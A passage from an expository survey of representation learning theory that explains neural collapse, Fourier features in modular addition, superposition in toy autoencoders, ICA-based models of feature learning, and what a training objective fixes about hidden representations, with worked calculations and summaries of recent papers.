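NC1, the usual measure of the first part, is the total variance within classes divided by the variance between class means. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) connects the pattern to the matrices above, but most explanations of it start from the loss.

The simplest explanation, called the unconstrained features model, treats the last-layer representation h of each example as a free variable rather than the output of a network. For fixed readout weights W, each example then contributes ℓ(Wh, y) plus a penalty on ‖h‖² to the training objective. This sum is strictly convex in h for the usual losses, so it has exactly one minimum, which depends on the example only through its label y. All examples in a class must therefore share one representation. Critics objected that real representations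 cannot vary freely, because they come from shared weights acting on real data.

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) answered much of this objection. It studied residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, and transformers, both with layer normalisation and weight decay. As the number of blocks L grows, the global optima of the full training problem approach those of a version of the free-variable model in which normalisation fixes the length of h. The optima of that model are exactly collapsed, for both cross-entropy and squared error. The theorem assumes equally large classes and places few conditions on the inputs. In the paper's experiments, collapse became more pronounced with depth, as the theorem predicts.

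A rough calculation suggests why depth helps. Suppose the network must move an example a distance D, so each of its L blocks moves it by D/L. If a block has one weight matrix, the movement is proportional to the weights, and the squared weights across all blocks add up to about L·(D/L)² = D²/L. This total goes to zero as depth increases, so rearranging the examples adds almost nothing to the weight penalty. If a block has two weight matrices, the movement is proportional to their product, and the squared weights add up to about 2D at any depth. For that design, the theorem needs a penalty whose strength shrinks.

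Suppose the latent factors in photographs of objects are shape, colour and lighting, which vary independently, and the label is the shape. At full collapse, the last layer depends only on shape on the training set, so no decoder could recover colour or lighting from it. Similarities between classes also disappear. A fully collapsed classifier for the earlier canary, salmon, oak and rose would place the canary as far from the salmon as from the oak, with a cosine of −1/3 in each case.

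Real networks collapse only approximately, so an irrelevant factor can remain in the last layer at a small scale. The linear R² doesn't depend on scale, as the coin network with c = 0.01 showed. Suppose the class is s = ±1, t is an irrelevant factor with variance 1, and the last layer is h = (s, εt). Then NC1 = ε², which is 0.0001 for ε = 0.01, but R² for t is still 1. A low NC1 therefore shows only that the factor varies little relative to the label, so a linear readout may still recover it.

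Collapse is an example of statistical identifiability without structural identifiability. In the model with free representations of fixed length, every optimal solution has the same last-layer representations of the training data, up to a rotation or reflection, whatever factors generated the images. The labels determine these representations, so networks trained on a different label for the same photographs would also match one another but would keep a different factor.

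The result also concerns only the last layer at optima. Earlier layers can keep factors that the last one discards. Súkeník and colleagues cite a kernel-based analysis of two-layer networks in which collapse occurs only under restrictive conditions. The pattern therefore depends on rich training as well as on the loss.

### Fourier features in modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two integers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Each integer switches on its own input unit, so the input format does not encode that 4 comes after 3. The network receives the latent factors, a and b, directly, but it learns to represent them as sine and cosine waves.

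Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They found that it converted each integer into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. Let ω = 2πk/p for a whole number k. The identity

cos(ωa)·cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)·sin(ωb) = cos(ω(a + b))

turns products of waves in a and b into a wave in their sum. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. Waves suit the task because they repeat after p steps, as the answers do.

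This explains how waves can solve the problem, but not why training produces them instead of, say, a lookup table. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) gave a reason in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, measured on the example where this gap is smallest, with the total size of the weights held fixed. When weight decay is very weak, the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss have the largest margin.

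In a network with one hidden layer and squared activations, each hidden unit adds w(c)·[u(a) + v(b)]² to the score of answer c.

1. Average the margin over all pairs (a, b) and all wrong answers. The worst case can't exceed this average. Adding a constant to w raises every answer equally, so let w sum to zero. The terms in u² and v² then average out, and each unit contributes an amount proportional to the sum of u(a)·v(b)·w(a + b) over all pairs.
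2. Write u, v and w as sums of waves. Waves of different frequencies cancel in this triple product, so the contribution becomes a sum over k of û(k)·v̂(k)·ŵ(−k), where the hats denote the amplitudes at each frequency.
3. Each term is a product of three amplitudes, so concentrating pays. Splitting a unit's weights evenly between two frequencies multiplies each amplitude by 1/√2 and each product by about 0.35, for a total of 0.71 instead of 1. The best unit therefore uses a single frequency, and the phase of w equals the sum of the phases of u and v.
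4. Different units should use different frequencies. For p = 61 and one frequency, the closest wrong answer scores only 1 − cos(2π/61), or about 0.005, less than the right one. Averaging over all 30 frequencies gives the right answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer −1/60. The worst case now equals the average, so no further improvement is possible.

Several units with the same frequency and different phases are still necessary, to cancel the unwanted terms that squaring creates on individual examples.

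The theorem measures the size of the weights by summing the cubes of the units' norms. Ordinary weight decay sums the squares instead, which favours fewer, larger units. This may be one reason the transformer used only a handful of frequencies when the theorem predicts all of them, though a transformer is also a different architecture. The prediction that each unit learns a single wave is therefore better supported than the prediction of how many frequencies a network will use.

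Boix-Adsera and colleagues later found related structure in Recursive Feature Machines, which have no hidden units. They trained the machines on half of all pairs modulo 61. Both the FACT and the AGOP versions eventually reached 100% accuracy on the other half, and both learned matrices built from circulant blocks, in which an entry depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers modulo 61. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sines and cosines, so these matrices have the same kind of structure in another form. But the two versions learned different matrices from the same training pairs, which suggests that the task determines the family of features but not which member of it a model learns.

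Since 61 is prime, the pair cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), with ω = 2πk/61, determines the latent factor a exactly at every frequency k from 1 to 60. But a linear regression of a on the pair gets an R² of 0.61 at k = 1 and only 0.002 at k = 30. Judged by R², the network with k = 30 barely represents a, even though its features keep all the information about a.

The waves a network learns depend on the task. Suppose the inputs are still integers from 1 to 60, but the network must compute their product modulo 61 instead of their sum. Every such integer is a power of 2 modulo 61, so a = 2ᵉ for some exponent e, and multiplying the integers adds their exponents. The same reasoning now leads to waves in e, which look like noise when plotted against a. The inputs are generated in the same way for both tasks, so no method that examines only the inputs could predict which set of waves a network will learn.

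### Superposition in toy autoencoders

The last structure comes from a model in which researchers choose the latent factors themselves. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small autoencoders to explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and what followed it.

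The input is a vector z of n independent factors, which the literature calls features, each nonzero with probability p. The network compresses z to h = Wz, which has fewer dimensions than z, and reconstructs the factors as ReLU(WᵀWz + b). The loss is the squared error, with a larger weight on more important factors. Column wᵢ of W is the direction that stores factor i. If there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap, and the network holds its factors in superposition if a decoder can still read them.

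Consider a network with one dimension for two independent factors, z1 and z2, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can use the dimension for z1 and drop z2, always predicting z2's average, p. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as h = z1 − z2, and decode them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This second scheme makes a mistake only when both factors are 1, because they cancel and both are decoded as 0. If z1 has importance 1 and z2 has importance I, the expected loss is I·p(1 − p) for dropping z2 and (1 + I)·p² for storing both. Storing both gives the lower loss when p < I/(1 + 2I).

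| Probability p | Importance of z2 | Loss if z2 is dropped | Loss if overlaid | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | Overlay |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.044 | Drop z2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0475 | 0.005 | Overlay |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.00475 | 0.00275 | Overlay |

Sparse factors are rarely active at the same time, so sharing a dimension causes little interference. An unimportant factor is worth storing only if it almost never interferes with an important one. With more dimensions, a trained network can give some factors their own directions, have others share directions, and leave out the rest.

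The table compares only two of the possible solutions. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation, for a version without the bias b, that found another. When both factors are important and often active, the best weights can have an alignment of about 1/√2 with each factor. The network then learns a good feature that stores only the sum of the two factors and matches neither one.

Scherlis and colleagues solved a quadratic version of the model in 2022 and found a sharper rule. Independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1 can share dimensions only if their fourth moment, which is the kurtosis used in linear ICA, exceeds the Gaussian value of 3. Below 3, each factor gets a whole dimension or none. A factor that is Gaussian with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise has a fourth moment of 30 after rescaling, well above the threshold, while a fair coin has a fourth moment of 1.

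In the trained ReLU models, overlapping directions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees have dot products of −1/2. If only one factor is active and positive, the other two outputs are negative and ReLU sets them to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. If all three are equally active, the directions sum to zero, so h is the same as for an empty input and no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

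Later work has revised this picture in two ways. First, the shapes depend on the model and on how the factors are correlated. Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic loss favours one large block of overlapping directions, whereas the ReLU model forms small polygons. Elhage and colleagues assumed independent factors in most of their experiments, but Prieto and colleagues found in 2026 that correlated factors can produce clusters and cycles. Factors that rarely occur together can have opposite directions, while factors that often occur together may get similar directions and help to reconstruct each other. Second, a neuron that responds to several factors is weaker evidence of superposition than it seemed, because rotating a layer that stores every factor in its own orthogonal direction produces the same mixed responses. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can also arise by chance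 from the initial weights, even when there are enough neurons for every factor.

### How much superposition can save

The early experiments showed that superposition lowers the loss, but not by how much it could. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on how far a layer with d dimensions can reduce the loss below that of always guessing zero. They used a close relative of the model in which the factors are equally important and symmetric around zero, there is no bias, and the activation is φ(t) = tᵐ for an odd whole number m instead of ReLU.

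Without superposition, the layer stores d factors, and each reduces the loss by order p, for a total of order pd. A linear decoder can't do better, even with overlapping directions. If the decoder instead uses an odd power m of at least 3 and there are more than dᵐ factors, the total reduction is at most of order pdᵐ, and a suitable W achieves this when p is below about d^(−m). For m = 3 and d = 10, ignoring constants, the layer then performs as though it had 1,000 dimensions.

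The upper bound holds because each output is a linear combination of products of m coordinates of h. There are at most dᵐ such products, and each can account for a saving of order p. To reach the bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct dᵐ directions with overlaps of order 1/√d or less. For d = 10, 1/√d is about 0.32, and its cube is about 0.03. The power function suppresses interference much as ReLU removes negative values.

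The condition p < d^(−m) is demanding because it means that, on average, at most one of the dᵐ stored factors is active at a time. For factors that are active more often, the proven lower bound is of order d·p^(1/m). The upper bound is the smaller of pdᵐ and d, provided the distribution of the factors' nonzero values is close enough to Gaussian. The two bounds meet again at p = 1, where superposition gives at most a constant-factor gain. Between these extremes the bounds differ, and simulations with 6,000 factors and 10 or 15 dimensions did not settle which is closer to the truth. Because the theorem assumes that all factors are equally important, it covers how many factors a layer can hold but not which ones it will drop.

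## Independent component analysis as a model of feature learning

ICA produces filters that respond to edges when it is run on small patches of photographs. Image classifiers learn similar filters in their first layer, although they are trained to predict labels rather than to find independent components. Some theorists therefore use ICA as a simplified model of feature learning, in which they can calculate how much data an algorithm needs to find a non-Gaussian direction in the data. The similarity between the filters doesn't establish whether they recover the factors that generated the images.

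### Edge filters from photographs

A filter is a pattern of weights the size of an image patch, and its output is the dot product of the weights and the pixels. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They looked for patterns φᵢ that could reconstruct each patch I as a sum Σ aᵢφᵢ in which few coefficients are far from zero. This method, sparse coding, minimises

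‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where λ and σ are constants and S is a penalty such as log(1 + a²). They trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings. Most of the patterns became striped, with a definite angle and width, and covered only a small part of the patch. The penalty makes the coefficients fairly sparse for any set of patterns, so Olshausen and Field compared the result with random patterns under the same penalty. The kurtosis of the coefficients was 20 after training and 7.0 for the random patterns.

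Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, got similar results from ICA itself, using 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels. They compared the ICA filters with two other sets of filters that also whiten the data. Principal component analysis gave waves that spread across the whole patch, and symmetric whitening gave small spots with a contrasting surround. The three sets differ only in the rotation, which whitening does not determine, and in the scale of the outputs, so the edges come from the higher-order statistics.

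In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) looked for the same process in image classifiers. They trained three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. At 50 points during training, they measured the excess kurtosis of the first-layer filters' outputs. It started near zero, rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and then levelled off. Snapshots of the filters in one network, AlexNet, showed edge detectors forming during the rise and sharpening afterwards.

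The timing is suggestive, but the two observations are not independent. Edge filters have high-kurtosis outputs on photographs, so any process that produced them would also raise the kurtosis. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) cites better evidence that classifiers use non-Gaussian structure. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, removing the higher-order cumulants from the training images lowered test accuracy by up to 65%. Higher-order cumulants are the statistics of a distribution beyond its means and covariances, and they are all zero for a Gaussian. The fourth-order cumulant of a variable with variance 1 is its excess kurtosis.

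### Searching for one non-Gaussian direction

To calculate how much data this kind of learning needs, Ricci and colleagues studied inputs with one non-Gaussian direction in d dimensions:

x = S(√β·ν·v + z).

Here ν is a latent factor equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, v is the unknown unit vector along which it acts, z is white Gaussian noise and β sets the strength of the signal. The matrix S whitens the result, so v doesn't show up in the covariance. The task is to find a unit vector w close to v.

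Let α = w·v be the overlap between w and v. In high dimensions, a random w is nearly perpendicular to v, with an overlap of about 1/√d. An algorithm therefore begins with a search phase, in which w carries almost no information about the direction of v. This phase often uses most of the data.

The length of the search depends on how the ICA score E[G(w·x)] changes with α near zero. Let ℓ be the density of the data divided by the density of a standard Gaussian, which depends only on v·x. The score is then an average over Gaussian inputs, E₀[G(w·x)·ℓ(v·x)]. Now expand G and ℓ in Hermite polynomials:

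h₁ = s, h₂ = s² − 1, h₃ = s³ − 3s, h₄ = s⁴ − 6s² + 3, ...

For Gaussian inputs, the average of hⱼ(w·x)·hₖ(v·x) is k!·αᵏ if j = k and zero otherwise. All the mixed terms disappear, which leaves

E[G(w·x)] = constant + Σₖ (gₖℓₖ/k!)·αᵏ, for k = 1, 2, ...

where gₖ = E₀[G(s)hₖ(s)] and ℓₖ is the average of hₖ(v·x) over the data. The first few ℓₖ are familiar quantities:

- ℓ₁ is the mean of v·x, which is zero.
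- ℓ₂ is its variance minus 1, which is zero because the data are white.
- ℓ₃ is zero because ν is symmetric.
- ℓ₄ is E[(v·x)⁴] − 6 + 3, the excess kurtosis, which is not zero.

The first non-constant term is therefore proportional to α⁴ if g₄ isn't zero. The power of this term, here 4, is the information exponent. The larger it is, the flatter the score around a random start. For d = 100, the starting overlap is about 0.1, so the excess kurtosis of w·x is only 0.0001 times its value along v.

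### How many samples the search takes

With unlimited data, FastICA would reach v in one step from almost any start. Its kurtosis update, E[x(w·x)³] − 3w, equals κα³v before rescaling, where κ is the excess kurtosis along v, because the contributions from the Gaussian directions cancel. Without the −3w term, which Hyvärinen included to speed up convergence, the result would be κα³v + 3w, and w would hardly move.

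With n samples, each of the d coordinates of this average has an error of about 1/√n, so the error vector has length about √(d/n). The signal has length of order α³, or d^(−3/2), so it exceeds the error only when n is larger than about d⁴. Ricci and colleagues prove this for a broad class of contrasts. They also ran FastICA with d = 50 and fresh samples at every step. The overlap stayed near its starting value of 0.14 with d² samples per step, but the algorithm found v within a few steps when given d⁴.

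The theorem covers only the first step, so it doesn't prove that the whole algorithm needs d⁴ samples. In simulations with d^3.2 samples per step, the overlap grew over several steps, although slowly and with large fluctuations. The signal grows with the cube of the overlap, so even a small improvement in one step makes the next much easier.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, updates w after every sample in its online form. A short calculation estimates how many steps it needs. With step size η, the signal raises α by about ηα³ per step. The random part of the gradient has squared length of about d, so rescaling w to length 1 shrinks α by about η²dα. The increase exceeds the shrinkage only if η is below about α²/d, which is about 1/d² at a random start. At that step size, α takes about 1/(ηα²), or d³, steps to grow. The proven requirement has the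 same power of d, with an extra logarithmic factor.

Ricci and colleagues reduced this to d² by smoothing the score. They replaced w with w + λz, rescaled to length 1, and averaged the score over random directions z perpendicular to w. The overlap of λz with v varies by about λ/√d, so averaging the fourth power of the overlap gives a term proportional to α²λ²/d, which is much steeper than α⁴ near α = 0.

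Smoothing also averages out noise, but how much depends on the contrast. FastICA's usual contrasts, such as log cosh, respond to variance as well as kurtosis. In whitened data the variance carries no signal but still adds noise to each sample's gradient, so smoothed SGD needs about d³ samples. The polynomial h₄ has no variance component, and with it smoothed SGD needs only d² samples when λ = d^(1/4). But choosing h₄ requires knowing in advance that the signal is in the fourth-order statistics, which Ricci and colleagues acknowledge is not possible in practice.

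| Method | Samples needed (ignoring constants and logarithms) | For d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | d | 50 |
| Limit for efficient algorithms | d² | 2,500 |
| Smoothed SGD with h₄ | d² | 2,500 |
| Ordinary online SGD | d³ | 125,000 |
| One step of FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 6.25 million |

The first row requires an exhaustive search, whose running time grows exponentially with d. The second row comes from analyses of broad classes of polynomial-time algorithms. FastICA can also work with about d² samples if a procedure by Auddy and Yuan chooses its starting point.

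### Three questions about the same direction

Identifiability theory concerns only whether the distribution of x determines v. Here it does, up to sign, although the directions perpendicular to v are Gaussian and remain interchangeable. How many samples any method would need and whether the algorithm in use finds v are separate questions, and the answers can differ greatly even for a single latent factor.

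For example, let ν be −1, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. It has mean 0, variance 1, third moment 1 and excess kurtosis 0. The distribution still determines v. In simulations with d = 25, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA picked up no signal, because its usual contrasts are even functions and ignore third moments. The first term these contrasts can use is proportional to α⁶, so by the same theorem they need d⁶ samples, or about 244 million. A contrast based on s³ would have an information exponent of 3, so online SGD would need about d² samples, or 625, again ignoring constants.

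FastICA needed fewer samples on photographs than the model predicts. When Ricci and colleagues ran it on ImageNet patches with 2d samples, the score on test patches stayed close to its starting value. With 2d² samples, the score improved from the first steps, although the theory says this should not be enough. They ruled out third moments as the reason, since FastICA does not use them. Heavy tails alone didn't explain it either, because the model needed as many samples as before when they gave ν a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

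The remaining explanation is that images are strongly non-Gaussian. The fourth moment along an edge filter was more than twice that along a random direction, compared with exactly twice in the Laplace model. But the estimate converged slowly as the patches grew, so this explanation is still tentative. Photographs also have many non-Gaussian directions. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* leaves this case open, and *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (2026) studies it.

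### Dependence between factors can speed up learning

Neural networks can also learn from higher-order statistics in a classification task. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) trained networks to distinguish two classes whose inputs differed only in these statistics. The networks succeeded with a number of samples proportional to d². With that much data, random features, a lazy method that trains only the readout of fixed random units, did no better than guessing.

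Even d² samples is a lot for images, and real networks seem to learn faster. Bardone and Goldt looked for the reason in a task where one class was white Gaussian noise and the other had three signals: a shifted mean, extra variance along a direction u, and a non-Gaussian factor along v. A two-layer network learned the mean first, then the variance, then the non-Gaussian direction, with long plateaus in between. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports the same progression from lower-order to higher-order moments in a more flexible data model. On CIFAR-10, however, Bardone and Goldt's network moved from one kind of structure to the next without a plateau.

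Making the latent factors dependent reproduced the smooth curve. The Gaussian factor λ acts along u, and the factor ν acts along v. The network began to learn v after about a million steps when ν was independent of λ, but after about 10,000 when ν was equal to the sign of λ. Tilting v towards u while keeping the factors independent did not help.

A single neuron shows why. Let a and b be its overlaps with u and v. When both are small, b grows at a rate of roughly

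c₁a + c₂b³,

where c₁ is zero if the factors are uncorrelated and positive if they are positively correlated. At a typical start with d = 100, a is about 0.1 and b³ about 0.001, so even a modest correlation dominates. The correlation makes v visible in the covariance, which is much easier to learn from. Bardone and Goldt prove that about d log² d samples are then enough for both overlaps to become appreciable, whereas learning v alone takes about d³. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026), which also has two hidden directions, an efficient algorithm likewise detects both once the ratio n/d passes a fixed threshold.

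ICA assumes that the factors are independent, but here their dependence makes learning fast. But the two results use different standards of success. Bardone and Goldt prove weak recovery, which means that the overlap doesn't shrink to zero as d grows. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses "feature learning" to mean weak recovery of the hidden directions. A neuron that weakly recovers two perpendicular directions at once must be a blend of them, like x1 in the coin example, whose overlap with each factor is 0.71. Such a blend would not meet the standard of an identifiability theorem up to signed permutations.

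### A false model with reproducible filters

If photographs were linear mixtures of independent factors, the right ICA filters would have independent outputs. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) measured how close the outputs come to independence. Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage over simple whitening had ranged from less than 5% to more than 100%, so they used the colour images that had given the largest estimate. Whitening with a random rotation removed 4.07 bits of dependence per component from 7 × 7 colour patches, and ICA removed only another 0.13 bits, or 3.20% of its total. For grey patches, the share was 2.39%. The advantage stayed small in larger patches.

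ICA's gain was small even though its outputs were still dependent. Eichhorn and colleagues tested for remaining dependence by comparing ICA with a two-parameter model in which the density of the whitened data depends only on the distance from the origin, so no filter direction is special. On held-out patches, this model improved on random whitening by 0.28 bits per component for colour and 0.29 for grey, compared with 0.16 and 0.09 for ICA. If the ICA outputs had been independent, no model could have beaten ICA by more than the small error in fitting each output's distribution. The linear ICA model of these images is therefore false, unless the search missed a much better set of filters.

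An artificial example of this dependence is a white Gaussian vector multiplied by a random number r, where r² is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. Any two perpendicular projections y1 and y2 are uncorrelated with variance 1, but E[y1²y2²] is 1.64 instead of 1, because a large r makes both large. Similarly, a patch with high contrast tends to make many filter outputs large at once. Every direction in the example has the same excess kurtosis, 1.92, so ICA cannot single one out.

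Photographs can't be exactly like this, because ICA reliably finds edge filters in them. Bell and Sejnowski got qualitatively similar results from several random sets of starting weights. As in the earlier five-point example, ICA has a definite optimum even though its model is false, but here that optimum is only slightly better than the alternatives. The filters describe the distribution of patches without inverting the process that produced it.

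Even a classifier whose filters matched ICA's exactly would therefore not have recovered independent factors. The actual match is looser, since Ricci and colleagues compared the two sets of filters by eye. Still, two such different training objectives lead to similar patterns, which suggests that image statistics help shape the first layer.

Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images built from sparse combinations of single pixels, gratings, or small striped patches, and each time it recovered the components they had used. The edge filters it learns from photographs are therefore not built into the algorithm. But photographs have no known components to check the filters against, and the factors in the renderer example, such as an object's position and the lighting, don't combine linearly. Moving the object or dimming the light can each change the output of the same edge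 filter.

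## What the training objective fixes and what it leaves open

A loss such as squared error or cross-entropy depends only on a network's outputs, and many different hidden layers can produce the same outputs. Even so, networks trained separately on the same data often end up with similar representations. Some of this agreement follows from the objective, and some depends on the optimiser.

### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

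A network with two linear layers computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix T, replacing W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged, so the output and the loss are the same for every input. But the hidden representation changes from h(x) = W₁x to Th(x).

Suppose the labels in the coin example are z1 and z2, and the hidden layer is h = (z1, z2). One choice of T changes the hidden layer to (x1, x2), which lowers the MCC from 1 to 0.71. Another changes it to (z1, 0.01·z2), which keeps the MCC at 1 but almost removes z2 from the layer's variance. The linear R² stays at 1 in both cases because T is invertible. The loss of a linear network therefore determines the hidden layer at best up to a linear map.

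An activation function between the layers removes most of this freedom. With rectified linear units, one can still reorder the units, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. A general T would change the output. The full freedom remains wherever no activation function separates two consecutive weight matrices, as in parts of a transformer's attention layers.

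Weight decay also narrows the choice of T, because the penalty ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² changes with T. When the penalty is at its minimum, W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, and the hidden layer can only be rotated or reflected without changing the objective. Weight decay also shrinks weights that don't affect the output, so in the network trained on the sum label it would drive the unconstrained weight c to zero.

### A criterion for what the predictor determines

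*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) extends this reasoning to any network. The network's predictor is f(x) = r(h(x)), where h is the representation and the readout r is everything after it. The fibre of f is the set of all allowed pairs (h, r) that produce f. A property of the representation is identifiable from the predictor exactly when it is the same for every pair in the fibre.

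The proof takes only a few lines because the criterion nearly restates the definition of "identifiable". The hard part in practice is deciding which pairs to allow. Whichever pairs are allowed, h must distinguish any two inputs that have different outputs, because r cannot map one value of h to two outputs. The hidden layer of a network that predicts the sum label must therefore determine z1 + z2.

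Most other properties fail the test if the allowed class is broad. Let q(x) be any function of the input, and define

h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), r^q(u, v) = r(u).

The new readout ignores the appended information q, so the predictor stays the same. But q could contain the lighting in a photograph, or a number that changes when someone flips the image. Knowing the predictor is therefore not enough to conclude that a representation is compressed, free of irrelevant information or invariant to flips. The value of the loss is even less informative, since different predictors can have the same loss.

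Narrowing the class can make a property identifiable again. For example, suppose r is one-to-one on the values that h takes. If flipping an image never changes the output, it can't change h either, so an invariant predictor must have an invariant representation. Sevetlidis also treats the optimiser and the initial weights as a rule that selects one pair from each fibre. Identifiability theory is then used to describe the fibre, and feature-learning theory to predict which pair training selects.

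### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen activations to test whether they encode some attribute. Sevetlidis used the construction above to show how a probe's result can change while the predictor stays fixed.

The network detected smiling in photographs of celebrities with 93% accuracy. Sevetlidis took the 512 values in its last hidden layer and appended each of 39 other labelled attributes in turn, which never changed the smiling predictions. Each time, the AUC of the probe for that attribute rose to 1.000, with an average gain of 0.137. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the probe ranks every positive example above every negative one. Appending random numbers instead changed the average AUC by less than 0.0001.

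The perfect scores were guaranteed because each probe had the answer among its inputs. The scores before anything was appended are more informative. Probes on the original layer reached an AUC of 0.973 for eyeglasses and 0.975 for hats, although the training labels recorded only smiling.

A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in a representation, but not that the readout uses it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as removing the information and checking whether the predictions change. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent either. In the modular arithmetic example, a sine and cosine pair determined the integer exactly but gave a linear R² of 0.002.

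### Similar accuracy with different representations

To see whether ordinary training methods also produce such differences, Sevetlidis used Waterbirds, a dataset of images made by pasting cut-out land and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to identify the type of bird, so the background is irrelevant. All the networks started from the same kind of pretrained image classifier, and each method had ten runs. For each run of the four methods that added a constraint on the representation, Sevetlidis chose the setting whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of the ordinary run with the same random seed.

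| Training method | Test accuracy | Background probe accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Penalty for changing under image transformations | 89.0% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

Effective rank is a rough count of the directions that carry the layer's variance. The bottlenecks reduced it from about 36 to 2, yet a probe could still identify the background more than 80% of the time. As with neural collapse, a factor can have little variance and still be easy to recover.

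These networks have similar accuracy, but they aren't in the same fibre. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background ranged from 54.5% to 63.1% across methods, although it also varied by roughly 8 to 12 points between runs of the same method. Some of the differences in representation could therefore come with differences in predictions. The variational bottleneck made the background harder to decode, but accuracy on the hardest combination was no better than with ordinary training.

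### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks with almost exactly the same outputs. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs and producing the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness as outputs. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input. Each hidden unit's activation can be drawn the same way.

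One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally added units and connections. The process had no target picture, but one line of descent eventually produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an ordinary layered one. They then replaced its weights with random values and trained it by SGD to reproduce the skull, and the resulting picture looks identical to the original.

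The hidden units of the evolved and trained networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry seems to appear only at the output, after 12 hidden layers. Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network widened the mouth or closed one eye, while changing those in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

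The trained network's structure is called a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute things that a single mechanism could, such as the two halves of a symmetric face. It is entangled because changing one part of the picture disturbs unrelated parts. The opposite is called a *unified factored representation*.

The disorder could have been an artefact of looking at individual units, since rotating a layer can mix orderly features. Kumar and colleagues checked this by examining the layers' principal components and by moving the weights in random directions, and the contrast between the networks remained.

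*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) suggests that the two searches found such different networks because of how Picbreeder worked. Picbreeder favoured networks whose altered copies varied in ways that people found appealing, so it selected for the behaviour of nearby networks as well as the current picture. The squared error on a finished skull does not measure how nearby networks behave.

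Mouth width is not a latent factor in the training data, because the data is a single picture in which the mouth has one width. No identifiability theorem could recover width as a factor from that picture. The evolved network's width factor came from the network's history.

### How far the skull experiment reaches

Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call conventional SGD, with a fixed architecture and a single target. They also cite evidence that having a target may matter more than the algorithm. When Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder to reproduce specific Picbreeder images, the resulting networks were much larger than the originals.

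Their extension to language models is more speculative. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that GPT-3 did not use one general method for addition, but the result doesn't reveal the internal mechanism. GPT-4 no longer makes this error, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may now use a unified method or may just handle more cases.

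The architecture also explains part of the contrast. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomized its remaining weights and trained it with a standard gradient method. Many hidden units became symmetric, although the structure was less orderly than in the original network.

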